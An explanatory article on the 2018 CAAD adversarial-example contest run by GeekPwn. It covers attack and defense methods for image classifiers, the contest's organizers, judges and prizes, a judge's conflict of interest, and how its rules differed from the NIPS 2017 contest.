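# Adversarial example contests organized jointly by Chinese and Western groups: GeekPwn's CAAD and later cases

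## Adversarial examples, GeekPwn and the origins of CAAD

The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) was a machine-learning contest that GeekPwn, a Chinese hacking event, ran in 2018. Some contestants wrote programs that alter photographs very slightly so that image-recognition software mislabels them. Others wrote classifiers meant to label the altered photographs correctly. KEEN, a Shanghai security company, runs GeekPwn, but the contest's directors worked in the United States. TechNode (2018), in an article that GeekPwn sponsored, named them as Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain, then Google's deep-learning research group, and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Jun Zhu of Tsinghua University in Beijing sat on the panel of advisers and judges. CAAD therefore appears to have been jointly organized, in the sense that people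 from both Chinese and Western institutions had a say over rules, targets, judging or prizes. It is harder to establish how much say each side had, because most of the record is GeekPwn's own publicity and papers by contestants.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is a photograph of a panda. An image classifier called GoogLeNet labeled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then changed the pixels by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, which is too little for a person to notice, and GoogLeNet labeled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Course slides from the University of Washington reproduce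 the figure with both percentages.

They called their recipe the fast gradient sign method, and it fits on one line:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on the correct label. Training lowers J by adjusting the model, while the attacker raises J by adjusting the image and leaves the model unchanged. The gradient, ∇J, gives the direction and rate at which J would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, as +1 or −1, and ε (epsilon) sets how much each pixel value changes.

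A pixel might have a red value of 120 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and a gradient of −0.003. Raising the value would lower the loss, so the attacker reduces it to 120 + 8 × (−1) = 112. A gradient of −3 would give the same result, because the method uses only the gradient's sign. If another value were 250 with a positive gradient, the formula would give 258, which an 8-bit image can't hold, so the program would clip it to 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this clipping step. The method is fast because it changes all the values at once, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it was designed for speed. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change needs a slower method.

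Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes matter because they add up. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If each of n inputs shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A color picture of 300 by 300 pixels holds 270,000 values. If ε is 0.007 and we assume m is 0.01, each value adds only 0.00007 on average, but the sum rises by nearly 19. Random noise of the same size does very little because its contributions mostly cancel out. Deep networks aren't linear, and earlier speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for small changes to add up in the same way. They took the success of such a crude method as evidence for their view.

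The number ε is also the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change. Mathematicians call this an L∞ limit because it restricts only the largest single change, however many values change. Papers often rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 16 is written as 16/255, or about 0.063. How much a given budget affects what people see depends on the kind of picture. Some of the 2014 experiments used the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset with an ε of 0.25, which is about 64 on the 0–255 scale. A change that large would be obvious in a photograph, but people can still easily read a digit in nearly pure black and white.

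As written, the formula produces a non-targeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label. The attacker computes the loss for that label instead of the correct one and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents both versions. Targeted attacks are harder. In 2017, Google Brain ran its own contest for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best non-targeted attack there succeeded 78% of the time and the best targeted attack 40%.

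Computing the gradient directly requires full knowledge of the model's structure and parameters, which researchers call the white-box setting. In a black-box setting the attacker lacks that knowledge, though some black-box attackers can send the model images and see its answers. Attackers in the NIPS 2017 contest and in CAAD could not do even that. Attacks are still possible under these conditions because of transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another. The attacker trains a stand-in model and uses its gradients to make examples that may also fool the target. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of examples that carry over at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. Attacking several stand-ins at once improves the odds.

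The most popular defense in those years was adversarial training, or training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. In the 2014 experiments, this cut a digit classifier's error rate on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error rate at 86% or higher, so the improvement came from the direction of the changes to the images, not from merely adding noise. The defense was far from complete, and when the trained model did misread an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

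A worse problem is what Kurakin and colleagues called gradient masking. A defense can make a model's gradients useless to an attacker while barely moving the boundaries between its labels. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, but adversarial examples made on another model still fool the model. Adversarial training often has this unintended effect. A researcher who tests such a defense only with gradient-following attacks will wrongly conclude that it works.

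### The case for contests

An ordinary classifier is fairly simple to test by counting its errors on held-back data. A defense against adversarial examples is harder to test because the attacker chooses the inputs. Kurakin and colleagues argued that testing a defense against attacks prepared by its own author isn't enough, since the next attack may work in a way the author never thought of. New attacks are also hard to evaluate, because a successful attack may be strong, or the researcher may have implemented the defense badly. A mathematical proof of robustness would settle the matter, but it is hard to prove anything about deep networks. A contest provides stronger evidence than an author's own tests, but falls short of a proof. Independent teams compete to write attacks, others compete to write defenses, and the organizers run every attack against every defense.

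Kurakin and Goodfellow were defending their own contest, but its results largely support their argument. The final round drew 107 defenses and 156 attacks. The winning defense, from Jun Zhu's TSAIL group at Tsinghua, correctly labeled 95.3% of the adversarial images on average across all attacks, but 11.8% under the attack most effective against it. A team testing alone would have had to think of that attack itself. The highest worst-case accuracy of any defense was 53.6%, achieved by the entry that finished 24th.

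The same contest also shows how much a defense's score depends on the rules. TSAIL's winning defense used a filter to clean each image before it reached the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues noted that defenses of this kind fail once the attacker knows about them, but the contest rules didn't let attackers inspect or query the defense. A high score under such rules is weak evidence that a defense would stop an attacker who knew about it, though it is decent evidence that it works against attackers who don't.

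### GeekPwn and KEEN

Software security researchers had for years settled arguments about a product's security by offering money to outsiders who could break it. KEEN, a company that finds flaws in other companies' software and reports them, came from this field. Its chief executive Wang Qi, called Daniel Wang in some English coverage, founded the KEEN team in 2011 after working as a security analyst at Microsoft, according to a GeekPwn-sponsored interview in TechNode (2018). The team made its name at Pwn2Own, an international contest in breaking into current phones, browsers and operating systems. KEEN's *The worldwide cyber security contest GeekPwn 2018 in Vegas and Shanghai* (2018) lists five Pwn2Own wins within three years. Outside the company's own publicity, Gizmochina reported two wins, one against Apple's iOS 7.0.3 in Tokyo in 2013 and one against Apple's Safari browser in Vancouver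 in March 2014.

Wang started GeekPwn in 2014. "Pwn" is hacker slang for taking control of somebody else's system, and the contest's slogan was "PWN Everything". Contestants could target any smart device on public sale, and succeeded by taking control of it, accessing private data or bypassing a security mechanism. At the Macau session on May 12, 2016, they found holes in routers, remote controls, smart cameras and supposedly hacker-proof safes. KEEN's *Winners of GeekPwn Hacking Contest Pocket Over USD150,000 in Prize Money* (2016) puts their winnings at nearly 1 million yuan (about $150,000). *Hackers show skills at contest* (2017), from the Shanghai news outlet Shine, describes eighty experts trying to hack 40 devices and services, including payment terminals and an automatic door.

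KEEN held sessions every May 12 and October 24 (512 and 1024 are powers of two). By April 2018 it claimed to have held eight, in Beijing, Shanghai, Macau, Hong Kong and Silicon Valley, though Huanqiu's report on that year's launch, *全球顶尖黑客大赛GeekPwn2018喊你去拉斯维加斯* (2018), gives the number as seven. Wang still chairs the event, now called GeekCon. Its Shanghai session in October 2026 stopped after a drone maker reportedly called the police (凤凰网, *黑客大赛被某头部无人机厂商报警，人员被带走，赛事暂停*, 2026).

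Press releases give different dates for when GeekPwn took up AI. In August 2018, KEEN (2018) claimed that GeekPwn had focused on AI security since its founding in 2014. Three months later, GeekPwn (2018) gave the year as 2015. In the oldest and probably most reliable account, GeekPwn (2017) wrote that it had begun researching the subject and approaching specialists at the end of 2015. It did not hold a dedicated AI session until 2017. That session had two kinds of entry. "PWN AI" meant attacking an AI system, for instance by unlocking a phone's face recognition with any face. "AI PWN" meant using AI to attack something else, for instance by synthesizing a person's voice to get past a voice check. GeekPwn reasoned, as a hacker would, that an attacker could exploit the mistakes an AI system makes.

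### The demonstration at GeekPwn 2016

GeekPwn credited one talk in particular with drawing its attention to this. At the Silicon Valley session of GeekPwn 2016, it wrote, Goodfellow showed that altered images can easily fool image recognition in the real world. (By its own dating GeekPwn was already looking into the subject, so the talk can at most have sharpened an existing interest.)

Goodfellow's own list of talks, in a copy on Tencent Cloud, confirms the event. It includes "Physical Adversarial Examples", a presentation and live demo at GeekPwn 2016 with "Alex Kurakan", evidently a misspelling of Kurakin. So Kurakin took part, even though GeekPwn and TechNode both named only Goodfellow. The entry is undated, but it appears between a Berkeley lecture on October 5, 2016 and a talk at Uber that same month. GeekPwn's Macau session that year was in May, so the presentation took place in October,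 most likely on the 24th.

Sources disagree about Goodfellow's employer in 2016. GeekPwn in 2017 called him an OpenAI scientist, which is correct, while TechNode in 2018 called him a senior researcher at Google Brain. Goodfellow (2016) signed the slides for his Berkeley lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, as an OpenAI research scientist. According to the speaker's biography for his talk of the same title at a NIPS workshop (2016) that December, he had left Google for OpenAI earlier in the year. He later went back, and the report on the NIPS 2017 contest lists him at Google Brain. TechNode probably gave the job he held when its article came out. Kurakin was at Google Brain all along, so the two men on GeekPwn's stage in 2016 came from different organizations.

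It is less clear what the audience saw. TechNode described the panda turning into a gibbon, but that figure was two years old by then, and it involves a digital file that the model reads exactly. The talk's title and GeekPwn's phrase about the real world fit newer work much better. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) studied models that get their pictures from a camera. The panda may have been on a slide, while the live part more likely used a physical object in front of a lens.

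Two of CAAD's three US-based directors had appeared at GeekPwn about 18 months before KEEN announced the contest. How those appearances led to CAAD is undocumented, and accounts differ on who initiated it. Huanqiu reported that GeekPwn took the lead and brought in Google Brain and Berkeley. But GeekPwn itself, that November, credited Kurakin, Goodfellow and Song with launching CAAD together.

### From GeekPwn 2016 to CAAD 2018

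Google Brain ran its NIPS 2017 contest in between, and CAAD adapted that contest's rules. In April 2018, KEEN announced CAAD as an event in Las Vegas that August. The contest that opened in May was instead held online, with an awards ceremony in Shanghai, and a live, invitation-only side contest, the CAAD CTF ("capture the flag"), was held in Las Vegas. Before the Las Vegas event, TechNode gave its date as August 10; afterwards, KEEN gave it as August 11.

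| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | Goodfellow and Kurakin give their live demonstration at GeekPwn's Silicon Valley session |
| May 2017 | Google Brain announces the NIPS 2017 contest, which opens in July |
| October 1, 2017 | Final submissions to the NIPS 2017 contest fall due |
| April 18, 2018 | KEEN announces CAAD |
| May 10, 2018 | Registration for the online contest opens, to run until August 31 |
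| August 11, 2018 | Six teams play the first CAAD CTF in Las Vegas |
| October 24, 2018 | GeekPwn announces the results of the online contest and of a second CAAD CTF in Shanghai |

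## Who directed, judged and paid for CAAD 2018

A contest may be called "jointly organized" when two laboratories draft every rule together, or when a company runs everything itself and names a foreign professor on its website. It helps to separate five roles. An event's owner decides whether it takes place, handles registration and holds the entries. Rule-writers decide what contestants may do and how to compute their scores. Judges apply the rules, and sometimes also choose targets, disqualify entries or give awards at their own discretion. Funders pay for the prizes and for the computers that run the entries. Some people lend their names, which attracts contestants and journalists but may involve no work.

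One person can hold several of these roles, and you can't tell which from a title like "director". A more useful test is whether people on each side could have changed the rules, the targets or the awards. A director who read a draft and approved it without edits would pass, because they could have objected. Someone who agreed to be listed as a judge and never heard from the organizers again would fail. The test doesn't require equal power. A company that owns a contest can nearly always overrule its guests, though a famous guest may then leave and explain why in public.

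The test is easy to apply when organizers publish their plans under their own names. Kurakin helped to run such a contest in 2018, the Adversarial Vision Challenge at the NIPS conference (renamed NeurIPS that year). *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) is a proposal that describes the contest's images, scoring formulas and submission procedure. It has eight authors, from the University of Tübingen, Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University and the Swiss institute EPFL, and any of them could have objected to a formula before putting their name to it. No comparable document has come to light for CAAD, so most of the evidence comes from publicists' descriptions of the people involved.

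### Ownership and direction

KEEN owned CAAD 2018 as the company behind GeekPwn, and nobody else appears to have claimed ownership. Descriptions of who directed and judged the event changed over the year.

| Date in 2018 | Source | Organizers | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Huanqiu | GeekPwn takes the lead, and Google Brain, Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department and others join it in launching the contest | Goodfellow, Kurakin, Song and others |
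| April 18 | KEEN | GeekPwn | Goodfellow, Kurakin and Song, among others |
| June 11 | TechNode | The GeekPwn committee, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Song | None named |
| Undated, before the August event | TechNode | Kurakin, Goodfellow and Song "co-directed" it | Kurakin, Song, Zhu and Wang Haibing, among others |
| November 27 | GeekPwn | Kurakin, Goodfellow and Song "jointly launched" it | None named |

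In April, KEEN presented the three US-based researchers as judges of a contest that GeekPwn organized. By the summer, they were described as co-organizers or directors. In a November release, GeekPwn credited them with launching the contest, in a sentence that didn't mention GeekPwn, but near the top of the release it called CAAD a new competition "launched by GeekPwn2018".

Translation may explain part of this. Huanqiu's article uses the phrase 共同发起, which translates naturally as "jointly launched". In the Chinese sentence, GeekPwn leads and brings in the others, but a publicist shortening it for an English release could easily have left out GeekPwn's leading role. Huanqiu also claimed more than the English accounts did. It named Google Brain and the Berkeley department themselves as partners, while the English accounts named three people and their employers. A professor can judge a contest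 without involving her department, and no announcement by Google or Berkeley is known to support Huanqiu's claim.

All five descriptions probably come from GeekPwn. Two are press releases, both TechNode articles include a note that GeekPwn supported them, and Huanqiu's piece reads like a recruitment notice. Their agreement on the same three names should therefore count as a single claim, which needs confirmation from someone outside the company.

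Papers by contestants confirm that the contest took place but give less information about its committee. *CAAD 2018* (2018), one team's account of the neural networks it trained to produce adversarial images, names only GeekPwn as organizer. A contestant who had registered on GeekPwn's website would name GeekPwn regardless of who drafted the rules. The overall winners, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), provide better evidence in *CAAD 2018* (a different paper with the same main title). They described the rules as nearly identical to those of the NIPS 2017 contest, which Kurakin and Goodfellow had organized, so Kurakin and Goodfellow's ideas shaped CAAD.

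That still doesn't show that they had a say in 2018, since anyone can copy published rules. The changes to the rules matter more, because somebody had to decide on them. For example, CAAD scored defenses much more strictly. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, which covers the winning defense, calls the new criterion "all-or-nothing". It is not known who proposed or approved it. If Kurakin or Goodfellow did, the American side easily passes the test, but the case is much weaker if GeekPwn's staff wrote it and nobody in California read the draft.

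There is good evidence that the people on GeekPwn's list had worked together before. The program of the NIPS 2017 contest's closing session, *Competition I* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017), lists Song as the invited speaker on adversarial examples, followed by Kurakin and Goodfellow, who summarized the results. Yinpeng Dong, Fangzhou Liao and Tianyu Pang then spoke as winners of the attack and defense competitions. Dong and Pang were doctoral students in Zhu's group. Zhu also co-wrote the contest report with Kurakin and colleagues, and it came out in the spring of 2018, shortly before CAAD opened. So GeekPwn's committee consisted largely of people from the NIPS 2017 contest, plus one GeekPwn employee. The members of an invented or purely decorative committee would probably have had fewer ties to each other.

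Still, no CV, talk or personal page has surfaced from the American side in which Kurakin, Goodfellow or Song describes directing CAAD. One obvious place for Kurakin to mention it was the proposal form for the Adversarial Vision Challenge, which asked whether the organizers had heard of similar competitions. In the August 2018 version, written when CAAD had been open for three months, Brendel, Kurakin and their co-authors replied that they knew of two, the NIPS 2017 contest and a benchmark run from Tübingen.

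The omission looks odd but is weak evidence, because the form asked about competitions "in the past" and CAAD was still running. The text also updated an earlier proposal, and its authors may have left that answer unchanged. A later chapter on the challenge, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), names the same two predecessors, but as contests whose experience the organizers had built on. The organizers had put their website and rules online on April 20, 2018, two days after KEEN announced CAAD, so they could hardly have learned from that contest.

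TechNode named four people as advisers and judges: Kurakin and Song, who worked in the United States, and Zhu and Wang Haibing, who worked in China. Wang Haibing directed GeekPwn Lab, KEEN's own research team. Goodfellow, whom KEEN had announced as a judge in April, isn't among the four. He may have dropped out, or the writer may have left him off, since TechNode wrote only that the panel would include these people. No account mentions a vote, a meeting or a division of labor. If the panel did vote and had only these four members, neither country's pair could have outvoted the other.

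CAAD probably passes the test on the rules. The American directors had written the model it followed, they knew the Chinese judge, and GeekPwn used their names for seven months without any known objection. The case is weaker for targets and awards. *CAAD 2018*, the paper on attack networks, says that "the organizers" supplied the 1,000 photographs used for evaluation, but doesn't specify which organizers. The awards changed between April and November, and nobody has explained who changed them.

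### The prizes and who paid for them

KEEN's April announcement gave each of the three tracks (non-targeted attack, targeted attack and defense) "a maximum prize of $30,000", which could mean the top prize or the total for the track. By the summer, TechNode was advertising $100,000 for the whole contest. In the final scale, which GeekPwn published in November, first place in a track paid $16,000, second $9,000, third $6,000, and fourth and fifth $1,000 each. That comes to $33,000 per track and $99,000 in total, so the advertised $100,000 was most likely rounded.

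If the April figure was the total prize money, the organizers later raised it by a tenth. If it was the top prize, they cut it nearly in half and spread the money over more teams. In both cases someone had the power to change the awards, most likely KEEN, as the owner.

Combining the scale with GeekPwn's list of winners gives each team's share:

| Team | Non-targeted attack | Targeted attack | Defense | Total |
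|---|---|---|---|---|
| ysharma1126 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $6,000 | $38,000 |
| TSAIL | $6,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $24,000 |
| FAIR & JHU | – | – | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Labmem2018 | $9,000 | – | – | $9,000 |
| NorthwestSec | $1,000 | $6,000 | – | $7,000 |
| Teaflow | $1,000 | $1,000 | – | $2,000 |
| RNG | – | $1,000 | – | $1,000 |
| dlight | – | – | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Kunlin | – | – | $1,000 | $1,000 |
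| All teams | $33,000 | $33,000 | $33,000 | $99,000 |

GeekPwn's release said that the overall winner, ysharma1126, "also took home $38,000 in special awards and mentioned prizes". The table indicates that this was the team's ordinary prize money, not a separate bonus. Two first prizes and a third prize total exactly $38,000, and Sharma and colleagues, who were that team, reported those placings. A separate bonus would have brought the contest's total prize money to $137,000, over the advertised $100,000. "Mentioned prizes" is probably a clumsy rendering of "the prizes mentioned above".

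No source says who put up the money. The most likely funders are KEEN or sponsors of GeekPwn as a whole. KEEN announced CAAD as part of an event with a prize pool of 5 million yuan ($800,000 by KEEN's conversion), and CAAD's $100,000 would have been an eighth of that. GeekPwn had advertised a pool of the same size in June 2017, nearly a year before it announced CAAD, so it evidently could offer this much without Google or Berkeley. KEEN was also offering up to $150,000 for a single successful hack in another part of the 2018 event, more than all the prizes in the online CAAD contest combined. Google could still have contributed, but KEEN named its famous judges when it announced the contest and would probably have named a famous sponsor too.

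The organizers of the Adversarial Vision Challenge disclosed more about their backers. Brendel and colleagues reported that Amazon's cloud division gave $65,000 worth of computing for the evaluation and that Paperspace, another cloud company, supplied computing credits as prizes.

Computing can be a large part of the cost of such a contest. In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, an attack could send a defense up to 1,000 trial images for every photograph it was trying to alter. Brendel and colleagues worked out what it would cost to run 100 attacks against 100 defenses on 200 photographs:

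100 × 100 × 200 × 1,000 = 2 billion queries

At 40 milliseconds each, that comes to about 925 days on one graphics processor. The organizers could cut this to at most 82 days by eliminating weak entries in early rounds.

CAAD's attackers couldn't query the defenses, which made the contest much cheaper to score. With 100 attacks, 100 defenses and 1,000 photographs, each defense would label each altered photograph once, producing 10 million labels. At the same speed, that would take less than five days, not counting the time the attacks need to produce their images. (CAAD had fewer defenses, just over 20 according to *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*.) A company like KEEN could have paid for that without a partner, but whether it did is undocumented, as is the source of the prize money.

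### A judge whose students won prizes

TSAIL, second in the table, came from Jun Zhu's group at Tsinghua, and Zhu was on the published list of judges. The team won $24,000, nearly a quarter of the online prize money. GeekPwn named Zhu as the team's instructor. Support for the connection also comes from outside the contest's publicity, in the catalog of TIB, a German library. Its entry for *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, a talk at GeekPwn's Las Vegas event, describes team member Tianyu Pang as a first-year doctoral student advised by Zhu.

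TechNode listed Zhu as a judge without mentioning TSAIL, and GeekPwn's November release mentioned him only as TSAIL's instructor. Holding both positions was a conflict of interest, however he acted. He may have stepped down from the panel in between, or left the room when his students' entries came up. Nothing indicates that he favored them, and favoritism isn't needed to explain their results, since members of the same group had won all three tracks of the NIPS 2017 contest.

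How much this mattered depends on what the judges could decide, which was probably very little in the online contest. A computer ran the attacks against the defenses and counted correct labels. Under the criterion described in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), a defense earned credit for a photograph only if it correctly labeled every attacker's version of that photograph. Applying this rule requires no interpretation, unlike choosing the best essay or the most creative hack.

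Two valid scoring formulas can produce different winners. One team in the NIPS 2017 contest came fourth among about a hundred on the official score, which decided the places. Kurakin and colleagues reported that an outside analysis put the team's attack first. That analysis worked like PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so beating a strong defense counted for more than beating a weak one.

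All-or-nothing scoring would have been a strange way for anyone on the CAAD committee to favor TSAIL. TSAIL's winning defense from 2017 scored close to zero when *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* applied the new criterion to it, using the five best attacks of that year. The group needed a better defense to place second in 2018.

A judge can also help a team without altering scores, by passing on useful information. Somebody on the committee chose the evaluation photographs, and somebody could presumably see rival entries before the deadline. It is unknown whether Zhu had early access to either, and he may have been an adviser in name only. The organizers of the Adversarial Vision Challenge guarded against leaks by collecting new photographs themselves and keeping the test images secret until the contest ended.

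*CAAD 2018*, the paper on attack networks, reports that its two networks took second and third place in the online contest's non-targeted track, but GeekPwn's list has Labmem2018 second and TSAIL third. The discrepancy remains unexplained. The simplest explanation is that the organizers let each team keep only its best entry, as many contests do, which would have moved TSAIL up a place. If so, a decision about eligibility raised TSAIL's prize from $1,000 to $6,000, and a judge with students in the contest should have had no part in it. The paper may equally have used a provisional ranking.

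The live contests left more room for judgment. According to a notice that LG_Cat posted on the forum of the hacking site Hak5, each team in Las Vegas would have to make a rival's classifier see "a specified object of the judges' choosing". Some targets are much easier than others, so a judge who picks the target can affect how hard the round is. For example, it is usually easier to make a classifier mistake a picture of one dog breed for another breed than for a fire engine. The judges' influence was limited because contestants didn't see the photographs before the start and, according to KEEN (2018), a random draw on the spot decided who faced whom. TSAIL won the Las Vegas event.

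In Shanghai, where TSAIL came third, the awards depended less on counting correct labels. GeekPwn gave three teams special mentions for "innovative solutions", which required a subjective judgment. It also credited the winners' success to a striking demonstration in which they fooled a commercial face-recognition service. In its account, GeekPwn doesn't say how many points that earned or who awarded them. Neither KEEN's report on Las Vegas nor GeekPwn's on Shanghai names the judges of the live rounds, so Zhu may not have judged them. Neither report mentions Kurakin, Goodfellow or Song being at the event, although KEEN's names two Berkeley graduate students who gave a talk.

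Organizers of two other adversarial example contests handled such conflicts by barring insiders from winning prizes. Under the rules in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, employees of Google Brain and of the Bethge lab in Tübingen, where several organizers worked, could take part but could not win prizes. The rule didn't mention EPFL, although two organizers came from there. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), the plan for another contest, with Goodfellow among its authors, has a broader rule: any researcher associated with the contest could submit attacks, but none could collect a prize. Its organizers had a stronger reason for caution, because people had to confirm that each attacking image was unmistakably a bird or a bicycle, and defenders could appeal.

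Kurakin and Goodfellow therefore knew of rules of this kind in the year GeekPwn named them as CAAD's directors. No equivalent rule is known for CAAD, though the rules GeekPwn posted on its website may have included a clause about judges and their students. But TSAIL did collect prizes, so either CAAD had no clause as strict as the other two, or Zhu was no longer a judge by the time the clause applied. If CAAD had no such rule, one reason could be that GeekPwn wrote the entry conditions alone and followed the habits of hacking contests, where a judge can usually watch a break-in succeed or fail.

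If the rules had barred judges' students from prizes, TSAIL's $24,000 would have gone to the teams below it. NorthwestSec would have gained the most, moving up in both attack tracks and winning $15,000 instead of $7,000. Teaflow and dlight would each have received $5,000 more, ysharma1126 $3,000 more, and the sixth-placed team in each track would have received $1,000. The same teams would still have won all three first prizes.

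## How the rules of the online contest were set

In security research, a threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. Claims about a defense mean little without one. A classifier might withstand changes of 4 steps per pixel value but fail at 32, or withstand attackers who can't send it test images but fail against one who can. A contest's rules define its threat model, so whoever set CAAD's rules also decided what its results could show.

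CAAD's attackers could not see the models they were trying to fool. They could change each pixel value only up to a fixed limit, and they had about a second of processor time per photograph. They altered image files directly, which Kurakin and colleagues call a digital attack and compare to uploading a doctored picture to a website. An attacker who has to hold an object up to a camera has much less control over the pixels.

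Contestants' papers are almost the only source for the contest's limits. TechNode's *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018) briefly describes each track and adds that a team could enter more than one. GeekPwn's announcement of the results also defines the tracks, but neither text gives a pixel limit, a time limit or a scoring formula.

### The NIPS 2017 rules

In the NIPS 2017 contest, whose rules CAAD adapted, contestants submitted programs rather than pictures. An attack program received photographs and returned altered versions. In the targeted track, it also received the label it was meant to make the classifier give. A defense program received pictures and returned labels. Kurakin and colleagues ran each program in an isolated software environment without access to the scoring system or the outside world.

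The organizers wanted a task that was hard enough to be interesting, familiar enough that teams could reuse existing classifiers, and based on pictures nobody had trained on. They used the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and gathered new photographs for them. An existing classifier generated candidate labels, and people checked them. Contestants got 1,000 of these images to practice on, and the organizers kept another 5,000 secret for the final round.

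This procedure made the photographs easier to classify than ImageNet's own, since a picture that confused the labeling classifier was unlikely to enter the set with the right label. Sharma and colleagues, in *CAAD 2018*, measured error rates of 2% to 3% for standard classifiers on the 1,000 unaltered practice images. An ordinary network in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* got about 21% of ImageNet's validation photographs wrong. Robustness scores on the two sets therefore can't be compared directly.

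For each batch of 100 images, the organizers picked a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random. The attack program learned the value only when it ran, according to Preferred Networks, a Japanese company whose team came fourth in the non-targeted track. If a program exceeded the budget, the organizers moved the values that were out of range back to the limit. With a budget of 16, for example, if an attack raised a red value from 120 to 150, the organizers would lower it to 136.

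Sharma and colleagues describe the 2017 budget differently, as any whole number from 4 to 16. They report that the fourth-placed team trained its attack for all 13 values. The organizers most likely promised only a range and then used four values from it. Either way, teams had to prepare for the whole range.

Each program had 500 seconds to process a batch, or 5 seconds per image, on a machine with 24 gigabytes of memory and an Nvidia K80 graphics processor. After that, the organizers cut it off and gave it the next batch. Kurakin and colleagues gave the reason for this rule, which was to limit the computing budget. They used 100 virtual machines in Google's cloud for the final round, and they needed a lot of capacity. With 156 attacks, 107 defenses and 50 batches, programs that used all their time would have needed:

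- 156 × 50 × 500 = 3.9 million seconds for the attacks
- 107 × 156 × 50 × 500 = 417.3 million seconds for the defenses

That adds up to about 4,875 days on one machine, or 49 days on 100 machines. Most programs ran much faster than the limit (the five best defenses took between 51 and 129 seconds per batch), but the organizers couldn't count on that in advance.

An attack earned a point each time it fooled one defense on one photograph, and a defense earned a point for each altered photograph it labeled correctly. Dividing by the number of chances put every score between 0 and 1. For a defense d facing a set of attacks A on N photographs, the formula was

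score(d) = (1 / (|A| · N)) · Σₐ Σₖ [d labels attack a's version of photograph k correctly]

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. This is simply d's average accuracy over all the attacks.

Some programs crashed or ran out of time, so the organizers scored defenses only against attacks that had processed every image, and attacks only against defenses that had done the same. An attacker therefore gained nothing by producing a file that made a defense crash. In the published results, TSAIL's defense earned 691,044 points and a score of 0.953164, so the maximum was 725,000 points, or 145 attacks times 5,000 images. The other 11 of the 156 attacks had failed on at least one image. By the same calculation for the attack tracks, 105 of the 107 defenses processed every image.

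Teams could test their programs on the public images in three optional practice rounds, on August 1, September 1 and September 15, but only the final round counted. According to Sharma and colleagues, contestants also had to release their code. This let CAAD's contestants start with working copies of the previous year's best programs.

### What CAAD kept and changed

| Rule | NIPS 2017 contest | CAAD 2018 |
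|---|---|---|
| Tracks | Non-targeted attack, targeted attack, defense | The same |
| Attackers' access to the defenses | None | None |
| Practice images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Final images | 5,000, secret | Secret, probably 1,000 |
| Perturbation budget | 4, 8, 12 or 16, revealed when the program ran | 32, known beforehand |
| Time limit | 500 seconds per 100 images | 1,000 seconds per 1,000 images |
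| Processor | Nvidia K80 | Nvidia P100 |
| Score of a defense | Average over all attacks | All-or-nothing |
| Release of code | Required | Unclear |

The new perturbation budget was 32/255, or about an eighth of the pixel range. This was twice the old maximum and 3.2 times the average of the four old values. An attacker could raise or lower each color value by up to this amount, so a red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 88 to 152. That range contains 65 possible values, compared with 33 under a budget of 16 and 9 under a budget of 4. People can often see changes of this size in a flat area such as a clear sky, though they will usually still recognize the picture.

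A larger budget helps attackers. In *CAAD 2018*, the paper on attack networks, three contestants who were researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) varied the budget from 1 to 32 and tested their altered images on a classifier they hadn't trained against. The success rate of TSAIL's winning method from 2017 rose roughly linearly with the budget. Their own method did poorly at the smallest budgets, but it overtook TSAIL's above 8 and eventually reached 99%.

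Everyone also knew that the limit was 32, so a CAAD team could put all its effort into that value. In 2017, TSAIL had written two versions of its targeted attack, one for budgets below 8 and one for the rest, and the program chose between them when it learned the value. In principle, a defender could also prepare for 32 alone. Sharma and colleagues tried a defense that kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, which reduces 256 levels to four bands of 64. They reasoned that this would remove a change of at most 32, but some changes of that size still move a value into another band. For example, adding 32 to 110, which lies in the band from 64 to 127, gives 142, which lies in the next one up. Values below 32 or above 223 are safe, but an attacker can push any other value into a neighboring band by moving it in the right direction.

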